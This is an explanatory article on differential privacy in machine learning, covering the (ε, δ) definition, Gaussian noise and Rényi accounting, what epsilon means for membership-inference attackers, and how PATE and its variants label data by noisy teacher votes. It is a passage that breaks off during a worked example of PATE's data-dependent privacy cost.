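# PATE and Gaussian noise in federated learning: what the privacy guarantees cover and where they fall short

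## What differential privacy promises

Machine-learning models can reveal parts of the data they were trained on. When a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient records, or a phone maker trains a keyboard on what people type, the model retains traces of individual records, and anyone who can download or query it can search for them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output, which also limits how much such a search can find. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, as Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal recount in their survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025). The 2006 work was intended for published statistics, but the idea also applies to trained models.

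Two attacks matter most here. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can do harm, since if every record came from one HIV clinic, membership reveals a diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the training examples. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes a version that uses gradients, the numbers by which training adjusts a model. The attacker feeds made-up examples to the model, compares the resulting gradients with the real ones, and keeps changing the examples until the gradients match. By then, the examples look like the originals. This is called gradient inversion when the gradients come from updates sent during training. Text typed on a phone is an obvious target because it can include passwords, private messages and search queries.

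Removing names from data does not prevent people from being identified. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched a medical database without names to public voter rolls, using only gender, zip code and birth date, and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. She later found that those three items single out 87% of the US population. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), retells the case. NIST issued the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

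Two training methods use differential privacy against such attacks. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). A developer splits the private data into separate slices, trains a "teacher" model on each, and has the teachers vote on labels for public examples. The developer then adds noise to the vote counts, trains a "student" model on the winning labels, and releases only the student.

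In federated learning, the data stays on users' phones or inside institutions, and each participant sends a server only an update to a shared model. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes a private version built with keyboard prediction in mind. It clips each update to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the average.

### The definition

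Take a randomised algorithm M and two adjacent datasets, D and D′, meaning datasets that differ by a single change such as the presence of one person. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M can be a whole training run and its output the finished model. For any set of outputs, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The two datasets can swap places in the formula, so the limit applies in both directions. An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data cannot meet this limit, except in trivial cases such as ignoring the data, so every method here adds noise.

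In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) suggests reading the formula as someone deciding whether to hand over a record would. S is then the set of all outputs that would lead to something bad for that person. Ignoring delta, at epsilon 1 a bad outcome that had a 1% chance without the record has at most a 2.7% chance with it. At epsilon 8 the multiplier rises from 2.7 to 2,981, so the same calculation rules out almost nothing.

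Mironov points out that delta, often described as the probability that the guarantee fails, can cover two very different kinds of failure. Protection may weaken gradually as outputs become rarer, or the secret may be revealed completely with probability delta. In an example of the second kind from Near and Darais, an algorithm that picks one of the n people in the data at random and publishes that person's data without noise can still satisfy the definition once delta exceeds 1/n. This is why practitioners set delta well below 1/n.

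The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a single change, which is set by the adjacency relation. Near and Darais think this choice is in many ways more important than epsilon. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If adjacent datasets differ by one purchase, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611 lattes. It gives no assurance about whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, which someone might actually want to know. If adjacent datasets differ by one customer, the guarantee covers both facts.

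McMahan and colleagues faced the same problem with text. One user may contribute thousands of training examples and type the same sensitive phrase several times, so protecting each example separately is not enough. A guarantee for single examples can be converted into one for users, but this makes epsilon larger, and they judged the increase too great for their setting. They defined two datasets as adjacent when they differ by everything one user contributed. For a group of hospitals, adjacent datasets might differ by one patient's record or by one hospital's entire dataset, and an epsilon of 2 means something different in each case.

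### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

How much noise an algorithm needs depends on how far one change can move its result. That distance is the sensitivity:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all adjacent D and D′

where f is the quantity that gets the noise and the bars measure ordinary straight-line distance. For a count of patients with some diagnosis, adding or removing one patient changes the result by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. A table of counts shows why the exact wording of adjacency matters. Removing one person lowers a single count by 1. Replacing one person with another can lower one count and raise a second, which is a distance of √2. A model update has no natural maximum length, so it has no finite sensitivity until clipping imposes one.

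The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every number in the result. A standard formula, valid for epsilon below 1, is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For the patient count, with epsilon 0.5 and delta at one in 100,000, σ is about 9.7. If the true count is 632, the noisy count would be within 19 of it about 95% of the time. The noise multiplier, which is the ratio of σ to the sensitivity, is also about 9.7.

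Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with delta at zero, whatever the epsilon. Under that same noise, true counts of 632 and 633 are almost equally likely explanations for most outputs, but the ratio of their likelihoods grows without limit as the output moves further out. The ratio passes e^0.5 only for outputs about 47 or more above the true count, nearly five standard deviations away. Delta allows for that far tail. The guarantee therefore fails gradually, although a reader could not tell this from the pair (0.5, 0.00001) alone.

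Laplace noise, an older alternative, needs no delta, but it requires measuring sensitivity by adding up the changes in all the coordinates. If a million parameters could each move by 1, that sum would be a million, while the straight-line distance used for Gaussian noise would be only a thousand. Gaussian noise therefore usually reduces accuracy much less for long lists of numbers, such as model updates.

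### Adding up the cost

Training uses the data many times, and each noisy release leaks a little more information. The simplest composition rule adds the epsilons, so ten analyses at epsilon 0.1 each have a total epsilon of at most 1, even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing the previous answers. This lets a developer fix a privacy budget in advance, which is a total epsilon at a stated delta for the whole run.

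Post-processing, meaning any computation on a private output that does not use the private data again, cannot weaken the guarantee. Once the noisy labels or the noisy model exist, people can train on them, publish them or attack them with any amount of computing power and outside knowledge, and the same epsilon and delta still hold.

Simple addition overstates the total, because the worst case rarely happens every time. For k releases, each at (ε, δ), the advanced composition theorem gives a total of

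√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is an extra allowance, so that the total delta becomes kδ + δ′. A hundred releases at epsilon 0.1 cost 10 by addition and about 5.9 by this rule, with δ′ at one in 100,000. Mironov's complaint is that the rule suits Gaussian noise badly. A single Gaussian release satisfies a whole curve of epsilon and delta pairs, any one point on the curve throws information away, and the choices multiply when one applies the theorem again and again.

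Mironov's remedy was to track a different quantity and convert to epsilon and delta only at the end. The Rényi divergence of order λ, for λ greater than 1, measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ]

It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each output, raises it to the power λ, and averages. A higher order gives more weight to the rare outputs where the ratio is large, and as λ goes to infinity the limit on D_λ becomes differential privacy with delta at zero. An algorithm has Rényi differential privacy at order λ with cost ρ if D_λ(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρ for all adjacent datasets. (Many papers write α for the order, and most write ε for the cost, which invites confusion with the ordinary epsilon.)

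Three facts make this useful. Costs at the same order simply add, again even when later steps depend on earlier results. The Gaussian mechanism has a very short cost formula, λΔ²/(2σ²), which *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) gives with the sensitivity written out. And a total cost ρ at order λ converts to ordinary differential privacy for any chosen delta, with

ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

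*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) sets out the definition, the composition rule, post-processing and the Gaussian mechanism in a proof assistant, software that checks proofs line by line.

For example, suppose an algorithm makes 100 Gaussian releases at noise multiplier 10, with a total delta of one in 100,000. The standard formula gives each release an epsilon of about 0.57, and adding these gives 57. Advanced composition gives a larger total, about 75 with delta split evenly between its two terms, because its second term grows quickly once each epsilon is this large. The Rényi bound at order λ is 100 · λ/200, or λ/2. Any order gives a valid epsilon, and the smallest is 5.3, at an order of about 5.8.

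The conversion still gives a looser bound than necessary. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal reproduce an exact relation between epsilon and delta for Gaussian noise, which gives an epsilon of about 4.4 for the same 100 releases. Epsilons of 57, 5.3 and 4.4 can therefore all be correct upper bounds for one algorithm, so any reported epsilon depends partly on the accounting method.

Epsilon also depends on the choice of delta. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee has an epsilon of 1.45 at a delta of 10^−2 and 4.39 at a delta of 10^−20. An epsilon is hard to interpret without its delta, and Near and Darais recommend publishing the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

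### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker sees the output and has to decide whether a given record was in the data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Now let S in the definition be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". The definition turns into a statement about the attack:

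true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

Swapping the datasets gives a matching limit on missed members. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) adds the two inequalities to show that the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). If a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the attacker's share of correct guesses is at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), or e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when delta is close to zero. At epsilon 1 that is 73%, compared with 82% under an earlier bound by Erlingsson and colleagues and 100% under a still earlier one by Yeom and colleagues.

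Few real attackers start from even odds. When delta is zero, Bayes' rule implies that an output can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, whatever the starting odds. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives this bound for any starting probability. The table below applies these formulas with delta near zero.

| Epsilon | Most guesses that can be right, from even odds | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest final probability of membership, starting from 1% |
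|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

At epsilon 1, an attacker who wants few false alarms can identify very few of the people in the training data. At epsilon 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain that someone's data was used, even if that seemed very unlikely at the start.

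An epsilon of 8 permits near-perfect membership inference, but it can still protect a secret that is hard enough to guess, because a reconstruction attack has to pick the right answer out of many. Suppose a user's typed text contains a random six-digit code, and the adjacency relation covers everything that user typed. Without the user's data, an attack would produce the right code one time in a million. With the data, the chance is at most 0.3%, plus delta.

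All of these figures are upper bounds on what the strongest attacker can achieve, not predictions of what an ordinary one will. The attacker in the definition may know every record except one and have only two candidates for the last. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the bound from Humphries and colleagues holds even for an attacker who chooses the dataset and the two candidates, and that in some cases an attack reaches it exactly. The formula therefore cannot be tightened for an attacker that strong.

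Weaker attackers can do much worse than the guarantee allows. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of a known pool. The paper constructs an algorithm that has no finite epsilon, yet this attacker is right at most two-thirds of the time. The algorithm is contrived, so the result does not justify treating large epsilons as safe in general. But it shows that attacks can fail even when the guarantee is weak, so their success has to be measured directly.

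### With your data and without it

Near and Darais explain the promise by imagining two worlds. In the real one, a person has a phone, a credit card and social media accounts. In the other, the same person lives in an off-grid cabin and nobody knows they exist. Differential privacy makes any result of an analysis about equally likely in both worlds, so any harm that follows from the result would have been nearly as likely if the person had lived in the cabin.

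This guarantee still allows others to learn things about you. Suppose a private analysis finds that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving out any one Joe would hardly change the finding, so the guarantee permits it, and everyone can now make a decent guess about the Joe in the cabin. According to the guidelines, differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you." Statisticians once hoped to prevent such inferences. Tore Dalenius counted a release as a disclosure if it let someone infer a sensitive fact about a person with high confidence, but later work showed that no one can generally prevent that while still learning something scientific from the data. Differential privacy, the newer standard, requires only that the release reveal nothing about a person that it could not have revealed without that person's data. It also does not cover other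 harms, such as theft of the raw records.

The definition also does not settle how small epsilon should be. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but many deployments use values between 1 and 20. Experiments have found that values in the upper part of that range may protect people in some situations but do not always do so in practice. When NIST announced the final guidelines in March 2025, Gary Howarth, a co-author, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", and that organisations would have to work it out each time they apply the method.

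## How PATE labels data by a noisy vote

If two models trained on completely separate data give the same answer to a question, that answer does not depend on any single record, because at least one of the models never saw it. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced PATE, a training method based on this idea, in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), and presented it at a conference in 2017. In 2018, Papernot and an overlapping group of colleagues improved PATE's vote and tried it on a much larger problem.

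### From private records to a released student

Suppose a hospital wants to release a model that sorts skin photographs into ten diagnoses. It splits its private records into 250 non-overlapping slices and trains one model, called a teacher, on each slice, using ordinary training without added noise. The hospital then collects unlabeled public photographs and has every teacher predict a label for each one. For a photograph x, n_j(x) is the number of teachers that choose label j. The counts for all ten labels make up the vote histogram.

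Next, the hospital adds random noise to every count and passes on only the label with the highest noisy count. A new model, the student, trains on the public photographs with these labels. The hospital releases only the student and can then delete the teachers.

The private records influence the student only through the noisy votes, so the post-processing rule covers everything that happens afterwards. *Privacy and machine learning*, Papernot and Goodfellow's plain-language guide to the method, explains that an attacker who studied the student's parameters could at worst recover its training labels, which the noise already protects. PATE does not protect the public photographs.

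The teachers have to stay secret because they trained without noise and may have memorised details of individual records. The hospital could keep them on its own server and answer outside questions by noisy vote, but each answer would use more of the privacy budget. Eventually the hospital would have to stop answering, or find new patients' data and train new teachers. A student avoids this because it uses no more of the budget once it has its labels.

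Each label weakens the privacy guarantee, so the student should need as few as possible. Papernot and colleagues gave their first student 9,000 images of handwritten digits but labels for only 100 of them. The student also learned from the unlabelled images, through a technique based on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates fake examples while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The student was the discriminator, and it learned to sort images into the ten digits plus an eleventh class for fakes. It could therefore learn something about what real digits look like even from images without labels.

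### Why one record can change only one vote

Papernot and Goodfellow use the example of a patient called Jane Smith, who has cancer. Her record is in only one of the four teachers' slices, and that teacher learns to predict cancer for patients who resemble her. When a similar public record comes up, the teacher votes "cancer", which turns a clear result into a tie, with two votes for "cancer" and two for "healthy". Without noise, a single vote like this could decide the published label, and someone who knew the other records could use the label to infer information about Jane. Adding noise makes the two tied labels equally likely to win.

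Changing one record can move at most one teacher's vote from one label to another. One count then falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the sensitivity is √2. The size of the slice and the kind of model make no difference. The analysis assumes that a changed record could alter its teacher's behaviour in any way, so developers can use any training method. Papernot and colleagues used neural networks for images and random forests, which are collections of decision trees, for tables.

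This also lets PATE use different definitions of adjacency. If the developer puts all of a user's data in the same slice, replacing that data can change only one vote. Replacing a hospital's entire dataset can also change only one vote if each teacher is trained on a single hospital's data. Protecting whole hospitals then requires the same amount of noise as protecting individual records, although there may be too few hospitals for their votes to outweigh the noise.

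The argument holds only if each record is assigned to a teacher independently of the others. If a developer instead sorted the records by date and cut the list into 250 equal parts, adding one early record would push others across the boundaries and change many teachers at once.

### Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

The 2017 version of PATE used this rule to pick a label:

f(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

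Here argmax_j means "the label j with the highest value", and Lap(1/γ) is Laplace noise with scale 1/γ, drawn separately for each count. Papernot and colleagues write that a large γ gives strong privacy, but their formula implies the reverse, because a larger γ makes the noise smaller. Their theorem gives each vote an epsilon of 2γ, which also rises with γ. In their experiments γ was 0.05, so the noise had a scale of 20 votes and each vote had an epsilon of 0.1.

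Noise of that size would overwhelm a vote among ten teachers, but it matters much less among 250. The experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Individual teachers were right only about 84% of the time on MNIST and 83% on SVHN. But their mistakes were scattered, and on average the top label beat the runner-up by more than 60% of the teachers' votes. The noisy vote was therefore more accurate than a typical teacher, at 93.2% on MNIST and 87.8% on SVHN.

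The 2018 rule, GNMax, replaces the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

M_σ(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + N(0, σ²) }

The reason is that extreme draws are much rarer with Gaussian noise than with Laplace noise. Let x now be the winning label's lead divided by the noise scale. Leaving out constants, the chance that noise lifts a wrong label above the right one falls as exp(−x²) with Gaussian noise, but only as exp(−x) with Laplace noise. This matters most when there are many labels, because each label gets its own draw and one extreme draw is enough to change the winner.

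For example, suppose a task has 150 labels, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 100 votes, and the correct label leads each of the others by 600 votes. The chance that any other label overtakes it is at most 0.16%, compared with at most about 8% for Laplace noise with the same standard deviation. With only two labels, the chances would be about 0.001% and 0.05%, a difference few developers would notice.

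Papernot and colleagues put the chance of a wrong label at a lead of 4σ at about 0.018 for Laplace noise and one in ten million for Gaussian noise. These figures are e^−4 and e^−16, without the constants. Their exact formula for GNMax gives about 0.002 for each rival label, so Gaussian noise has a real but far smaller advantage at that lead.

A safer lead also reduces the privacy loss, because the analysis computes each vote's loss from how strongly the teachers agreed. In a comparison of the two rules with 1,000 teachers and 150 labels, GNMax consistently had a lower privacy loss at the same accuracy.

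In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) looked for better noise among a family of distributions whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ). Laplace noise is the case β = 1 and Gaussian noise is β = 2, while higher values give thinner tails. Using the original vote histograms from MNIST and SVHN, they compared label accuracy for 20 values of β between 1 and 4 at equal privacy guarantees. Every value from 1 to 2.5 did about equally well, and larger ones did slightly worse. In simulated votes, values near 2 were close to optimal whenever the correct label had the most votes.

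Gaussian noise is a good default, but these results do not show that it beats Laplace noise on every task. The evidence for a large benefit comes from the 150-label task. MNIST and SVHN have ten labels each, so the advantage of Gaussian noise's thin tails should be small there.

### Declining to answer

GNMax answers every question the student asks, including those on which the teachers are badly split. These are the worst questions to answer. One changed vote is more likely to affect the result, so the privacy cost is high, and the winning label is also more likely to be wrong. Confident-GNMax, another product of the 2018 work, tries to skip them:

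1. Take the highest vote count and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁.
2. If the result is below a threshold T, return no label. The student discards that input.
3. Otherwise, run GNMax on the original counts with fresh noise, using a smaller standard deviation σ₂.

The first step needs noise because even the pass-or-fail result depends on private data. That step adds to the privacy loss for every question, whereas the third step adds to it only when a question passes. This is why σ₁ is usually much larger than σ₂.

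With so much noise, the test is quite imprecise. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers, a threshold of 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. A unanimous vote would pass about 63% of the time, and a vote in which the top label got only half the votes would still pass about 31% of the time. The test raises the share of answered questions on which teachers agree strongly, but it still passes many with weak agreement and rejects many with strong agreement. A larger ensemble allows a more precise test. With 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500, the same two kinds of question would pass about 84% and 25% of the time.

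Discarding questions does not necessarily hurt the student. In some experiments, students trained on the private labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private labels. But the teachers tend to disagree about unusual inputs, so the discarded inputs are not a random sample, and the student may be trained on fewer examples of the cases that are hardest to classify.

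Confident-GNMax can still spend budget on labels that the student would have predicted anyway. Interactive-GNMax adds the student's own predictions to the test:

1. The student assigns a probability to each label. Multiply each probability by the number of teachers, which turns it into an imaginary vote count.
2. Subtract these imaginary counts from the teachers' real ones, take the largest difference, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁.
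3. If the result reaches the threshold T, the teachers and the student disagree strongly. Run GNMax and give the student the winning label.
4. If it does not, and the student's highest probability is above a chosen cut-off, the student trains on its own prediction.
5. In all other cases, return no label.

Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers label an image a comma. A student that gives "comma" a probability of 20% has an imaginary count of 1,000. The difference is 3,500 votes, so the question has a good chance of passing a threshold of 3,500. If the student's probabilities match the teachers' votes, the differences are close to zero, and the question passes about 4% of the time when σ₁ = 2,000.

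Using the student's predictions causes no further privacy loss, because the student learned only from private labels. The comparison with the teachers comes first, so the teachers will usually correct a student that is confident but wrong before it can reinforce its mistake. An untrained student has no useful predictions to compare, so the developer starts with Confident-GNMax and switches later.

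### What the students achieved

The largest test in 2018 used Glyph, a private dataset of about 65 million small images. Each shows one of 150 symbols taken from more than 500,000 computer fonts. By design, some symbols were five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images had the wrong label. Papernot and colleagues trained 5,000 teachers on about 13,000 images each. They also tested PATE on Adult, a table of census records.

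| Dataset | Rule | Labels given to the student | Epsilon | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident-GNMax | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
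| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Delta is one in 100,000 for MNIST and Adult, one in a million for SVHN, and one in 100 million for Glyph. The text of the 2018 paper gives a Glyph result for Confident-GNMax of 73.5% at an epsilon of 1.02, which does not match the paper's results table.

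These were strong results for their time. The best earlier private model on MNIST had reached 97% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. An earlier system for SVHN had reached about 92%, but its reported epsilon was above 2 for each of more than 300,000 parameters. The total was therefore over 600,000, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

Extra labels were not always worth the weaker privacy guarantee. On MNIST, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 raised the 2017 student's accuracy only from 98.0% to 98.1%, while epsilon rose from 2.04 to 8.03. But on SVHN, going from 500 labels to 1,000 raised accuracy from 82.7% to 90.7%, while epsilon rose from 5.04 to 8.19.

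On Glyph, a more realistic test than MNIST, the best private student was still nearly seven percentage points less accurate than the model trained without privacy. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the untidy data was responsible. It takes many queries to collect enough labels for rare symbols, and the teachers agree less about mislabelled images. Even a student trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77%, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap.

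The Interactive-GNMax result needed two rounds. The first sent 6,000 questions to Confident-GNMax, with settings chosen to answer about 3,400 of them, at an epsilon of about 0.59. The second sent another 10,000 to Interactive-GNMax. Checking whether to answer used between a third and a half of the privacy budget.

### What PATE needs

The most restrictive requirement is public data. The student's unlabelled inputs have to resemble the private ones, or the teachers will vote on inputs unlike those they were trained on and the student will learn the wrong task. The early experiments could not test how hard this requirement is to meet, because their "public" inputs matched the private data almost perfectly. For MNIST, SVHN and Adult, these inputs came from the same benchmark's test set, and for Glyph they came from held-out images.

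Papernot and colleagues argued that the need for public data should not be very limiting, because public collections exist for text, images and medical data. In *TabPATE*, however, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) say that suitable public data is often unavailable for sensitive tables, such as patient or financial records. The difficulty probably depends on the field, since public photographs of house numbers are easy to find but a bank's transaction records have no obvious public equivalent.

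PATE also requires enough private data to divide among the teachers. More teachers usually give the winning label a larger lead, which lets the developer add more noise, but each teacher then has less data to train on. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 250 teachers get 240 each. That is enough for simple digits, though the average teacher was still about 15 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the whole set. A clinic with 1,000 patients could give each of 250 teachers data from only four patients. Training hundreds or thousands of models also takes a lot of computation. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a variant, sPATE, that trains the teachers in parallel and compresses them.

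The rule also assumes a fairly small, fixed set of labels. Thousands of labels would spread the votes more thinly and make the noise more likely to put a wrong label first. Text is harder still, since each word or word fragment would need a new vote over a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

To predict a number instead of a label, TabPATE rescales each teacher's prediction to lie between 0 and 1, averages the predictions and adds Gaussian noise. With K teachers, one record can move the average by at most 1/K. In tests on eight datasets, error was measured on a scale where always guessing the mean scores about 1. The best version had an average error of 0.76 at an epsilon of 10, compared with 0.41 for the non-private model.

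Some later variants of PATE accommodate people who want different levels of protection. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe one that copies a record to several teachers if its owner accepts a larger privacy budget, so that record can change several votes. Another keeps the slices separate and gives more weight to teachers whose data has a larger budget.

### Replacing the public data

Developers can do without public data by generating the student's inputs. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that generated data is not automatically private, because a generator can memorise real records and reproduce near-copies of them. PATE-GAN, published in 2019, uses a noisy vote to prevent this.

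As in ordinary PATE, each teacher trains on a separate slice of the private data, but here the teachers are discriminators that learn to tell real records from generated ones. The generator produces a record, the teachers vote on whether it is real or fake, and a student discriminator trains on the noisy result. The generator then learns to produce records that the student classifies as real. Neither the generator nor the student has access to real records, so the generator can be private and still produce any amount of synthetic data.

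PATE-GAN became one of the two most popular private generators for tabular data, but the available software does not match the design. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public implementations, three of them by some of PATE-GAN's original authors, and none reproduced the published results. On average, classifiers trained on the synthetic data beat chance by a margin 25% to 77% smaller than the published one.

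Ganev and colleagues also found 19 privacy violations, and all six implementations leaked more than their stated epsilon allowed. Four mishandled the division of data among teachers, which limits each record to one vote. Two did not use PATE at all. They trained a single discriminator on all the private data and did not track the privacy budget. One of these two was the code released with the original paper.

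These are software failures, and the theorem behind PATE-GAN may be sound, but they make comparisons between methods hard to trust. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a survey, cites a comparative study in which PATE-based generators often balanced privacy and usefulness better than DP-SGD when the data could be divided effectively. DP-SGD, the most common method of private training, clips the gradient from each example and adds Gaussian noise at every step. If a comparison used a faulty version of PATE-GAN, its results would not be at the stated epsilon. For tables, Ponomareva and colleagues report that a different approach still dominates, which measures selected statistics with noise and builds synthetic records to match them.

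TabPATE uses generated inputs in a simpler way. It works with models already trained on tables that can make predictions from a few labelled records supplied with each query. Every teacher is the same model, given a different slice of the private records as examples. TabPATE creates new records by sampling values from each column's permitted range, has the teachers label them with Confident-GNMax, and releases the labelled records for the student to use as examples.

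Wahdany and colleagues tested TabPATE on five small datasets, with between 748 and 5,404 records. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight and is 50% for random guessing between two classes. At an epsilon of 10, TabPATE reached 71.2%, compared with 68.6% for PromptPATE, a related method that needs public data, and 76.7% without privacy. The gap between the two private methods is smaller than the variation in the results, so it may be due to chance. At an epsilon of 1, TabPATE reached 55.6%, not far above guessing, and PromptPATE reached 61.3%. Made-up records seem to be a workable substitute for real public data when epsilon is large, but public data helps a lot when epsilon is small.

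### How far to trust small gains

Private training has an extra source of randomness, noise that differs from run to run, so a method can look better than its rivals by luck. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, tested 11 techniques that their inventors had presented as the best available. They reproduced the published results for all 11, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvements on other datasets or models. The study covers image models trained with DP-SGD and does not test PATE.

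To measure the effect of luck, Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same image classifier 500 times with different random seeds. The best and worst runs were 3.6 percentage points apart without privacy and 5.6 points apart at an epsilon of 4. They then simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, reports the best three runs, and compares them with three random runs of the same method. At an epsilon of 0.5, a common rule of thumb wrongly rated the "new" method as better about 40% of the time. A paired t-test, a stricter statistical check, made the same mistake about 19% of the time.

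Some of PATE's reported accuracy gains are small enough that chance could explain them. The 2017 student scored 98.0% on MNIST in a test on only 1,000 images, where chance typically moves a score by about 0.4 points. The later improvement to 98.5% is barely larger. The fall in epsilon on SVHN, from 8.19 to 4.96, depends much less on chance because it is calculated from the votes, not from a test score.

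## What each PATE vote costs in privacy

The 2018 MNIST student received 286 labels at a reported epsilon of 1.97. Reproducing that figure requires knowing how the 250 teachers voted, as well as the number of labels and the amount of noise.

### The cost of any vote

Changing one record can change at most one teacher's vote, so the vote histogram has a sensitivity of Δ = √2. Gaussian noise limits the Rényi privacy loss at order λ to at most λΔ²/(2σ²), which is λ/σ² for GNMax. This bound holds for every possible set of votes, including a tie.

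*A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2023) explains that the √2 applies whether someone replaces, adds or removes a record. In all three cases, one teacher trains on different data and still casts one vote. DP-SGD papers usually consider only adding or removing a record, and a simple conversion to cover replacement doubles their epsilon. A PATE guarantee can therefore cover slightly more than a DP-SGD guarantee with the same epsilon.

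For the MNIST student, σ was 40, so the privacy loss from 286 labels is 286λ/1,600, or about 0.179λ. At order λ = 9 that is 1.61, and converting to a delta of one in 100,000 adds 1.44. The total epsilon is 3.05, and no other order gives a lower total.

Confident-GNMax's consensus tests also use some of the privacy budget. The student sent 640 queries to get its labels, and each query required a test with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 150 votes. One changed vote can move the highest count by at most 1, so each test adds only λ/(2 · 150²) to the privacy loss. Together, the 640 tests raise the worst-case epsilon from 3.05 to 3.17.

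The published ε of 1.97 is much lower because the worst-case formula gives the privacy loss from publishing all ten noisy vote counts, while GNMax shows the student only the winning label.

### When the teachers agree

If 214 of 250 teachers choose the same digit, that digit will almost certainly win however any one teacher votes, so an attacker who sees it win learns almost nothing about that teacher's data. Papernot and colleagues based a data-dependent analysis on this, which calculates the privacy loss for each label from the actual votes.

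The analysis starts with the chance that some other label wins. The top label and a rival each get their own noise, so the difference between the two noises has a standard deviation of σ√2. Adding up each rival's chance of overtaking the top label gives the bound

q = ½ · Σ erfc((n_top − n_i)/(2σ))

Here n_top is the highest count, n_i is the count for a rival label, and the sum covers all rivals. The complementary error function, erfc, measures the tail of a bell curve. The sum slightly overstates the chance because it counts a draw twice when two rivals both overtake the top label.

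Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, reprint some of the original MNIST vote histograms. One comes from the third of images with the strongest agreement:

[4, 7, 6, 8, 4, 2, 0, 214, 4, 1]

At σ = 40, q is about 0.00094. It would rise only to 0.00102 if one of the 214 teachers switched its vote to the runner-up.

Another histogram comes from the third with the weakest agreement:

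[4, 7, 117, 99, 4, 4, 0, 10, 4, 1]

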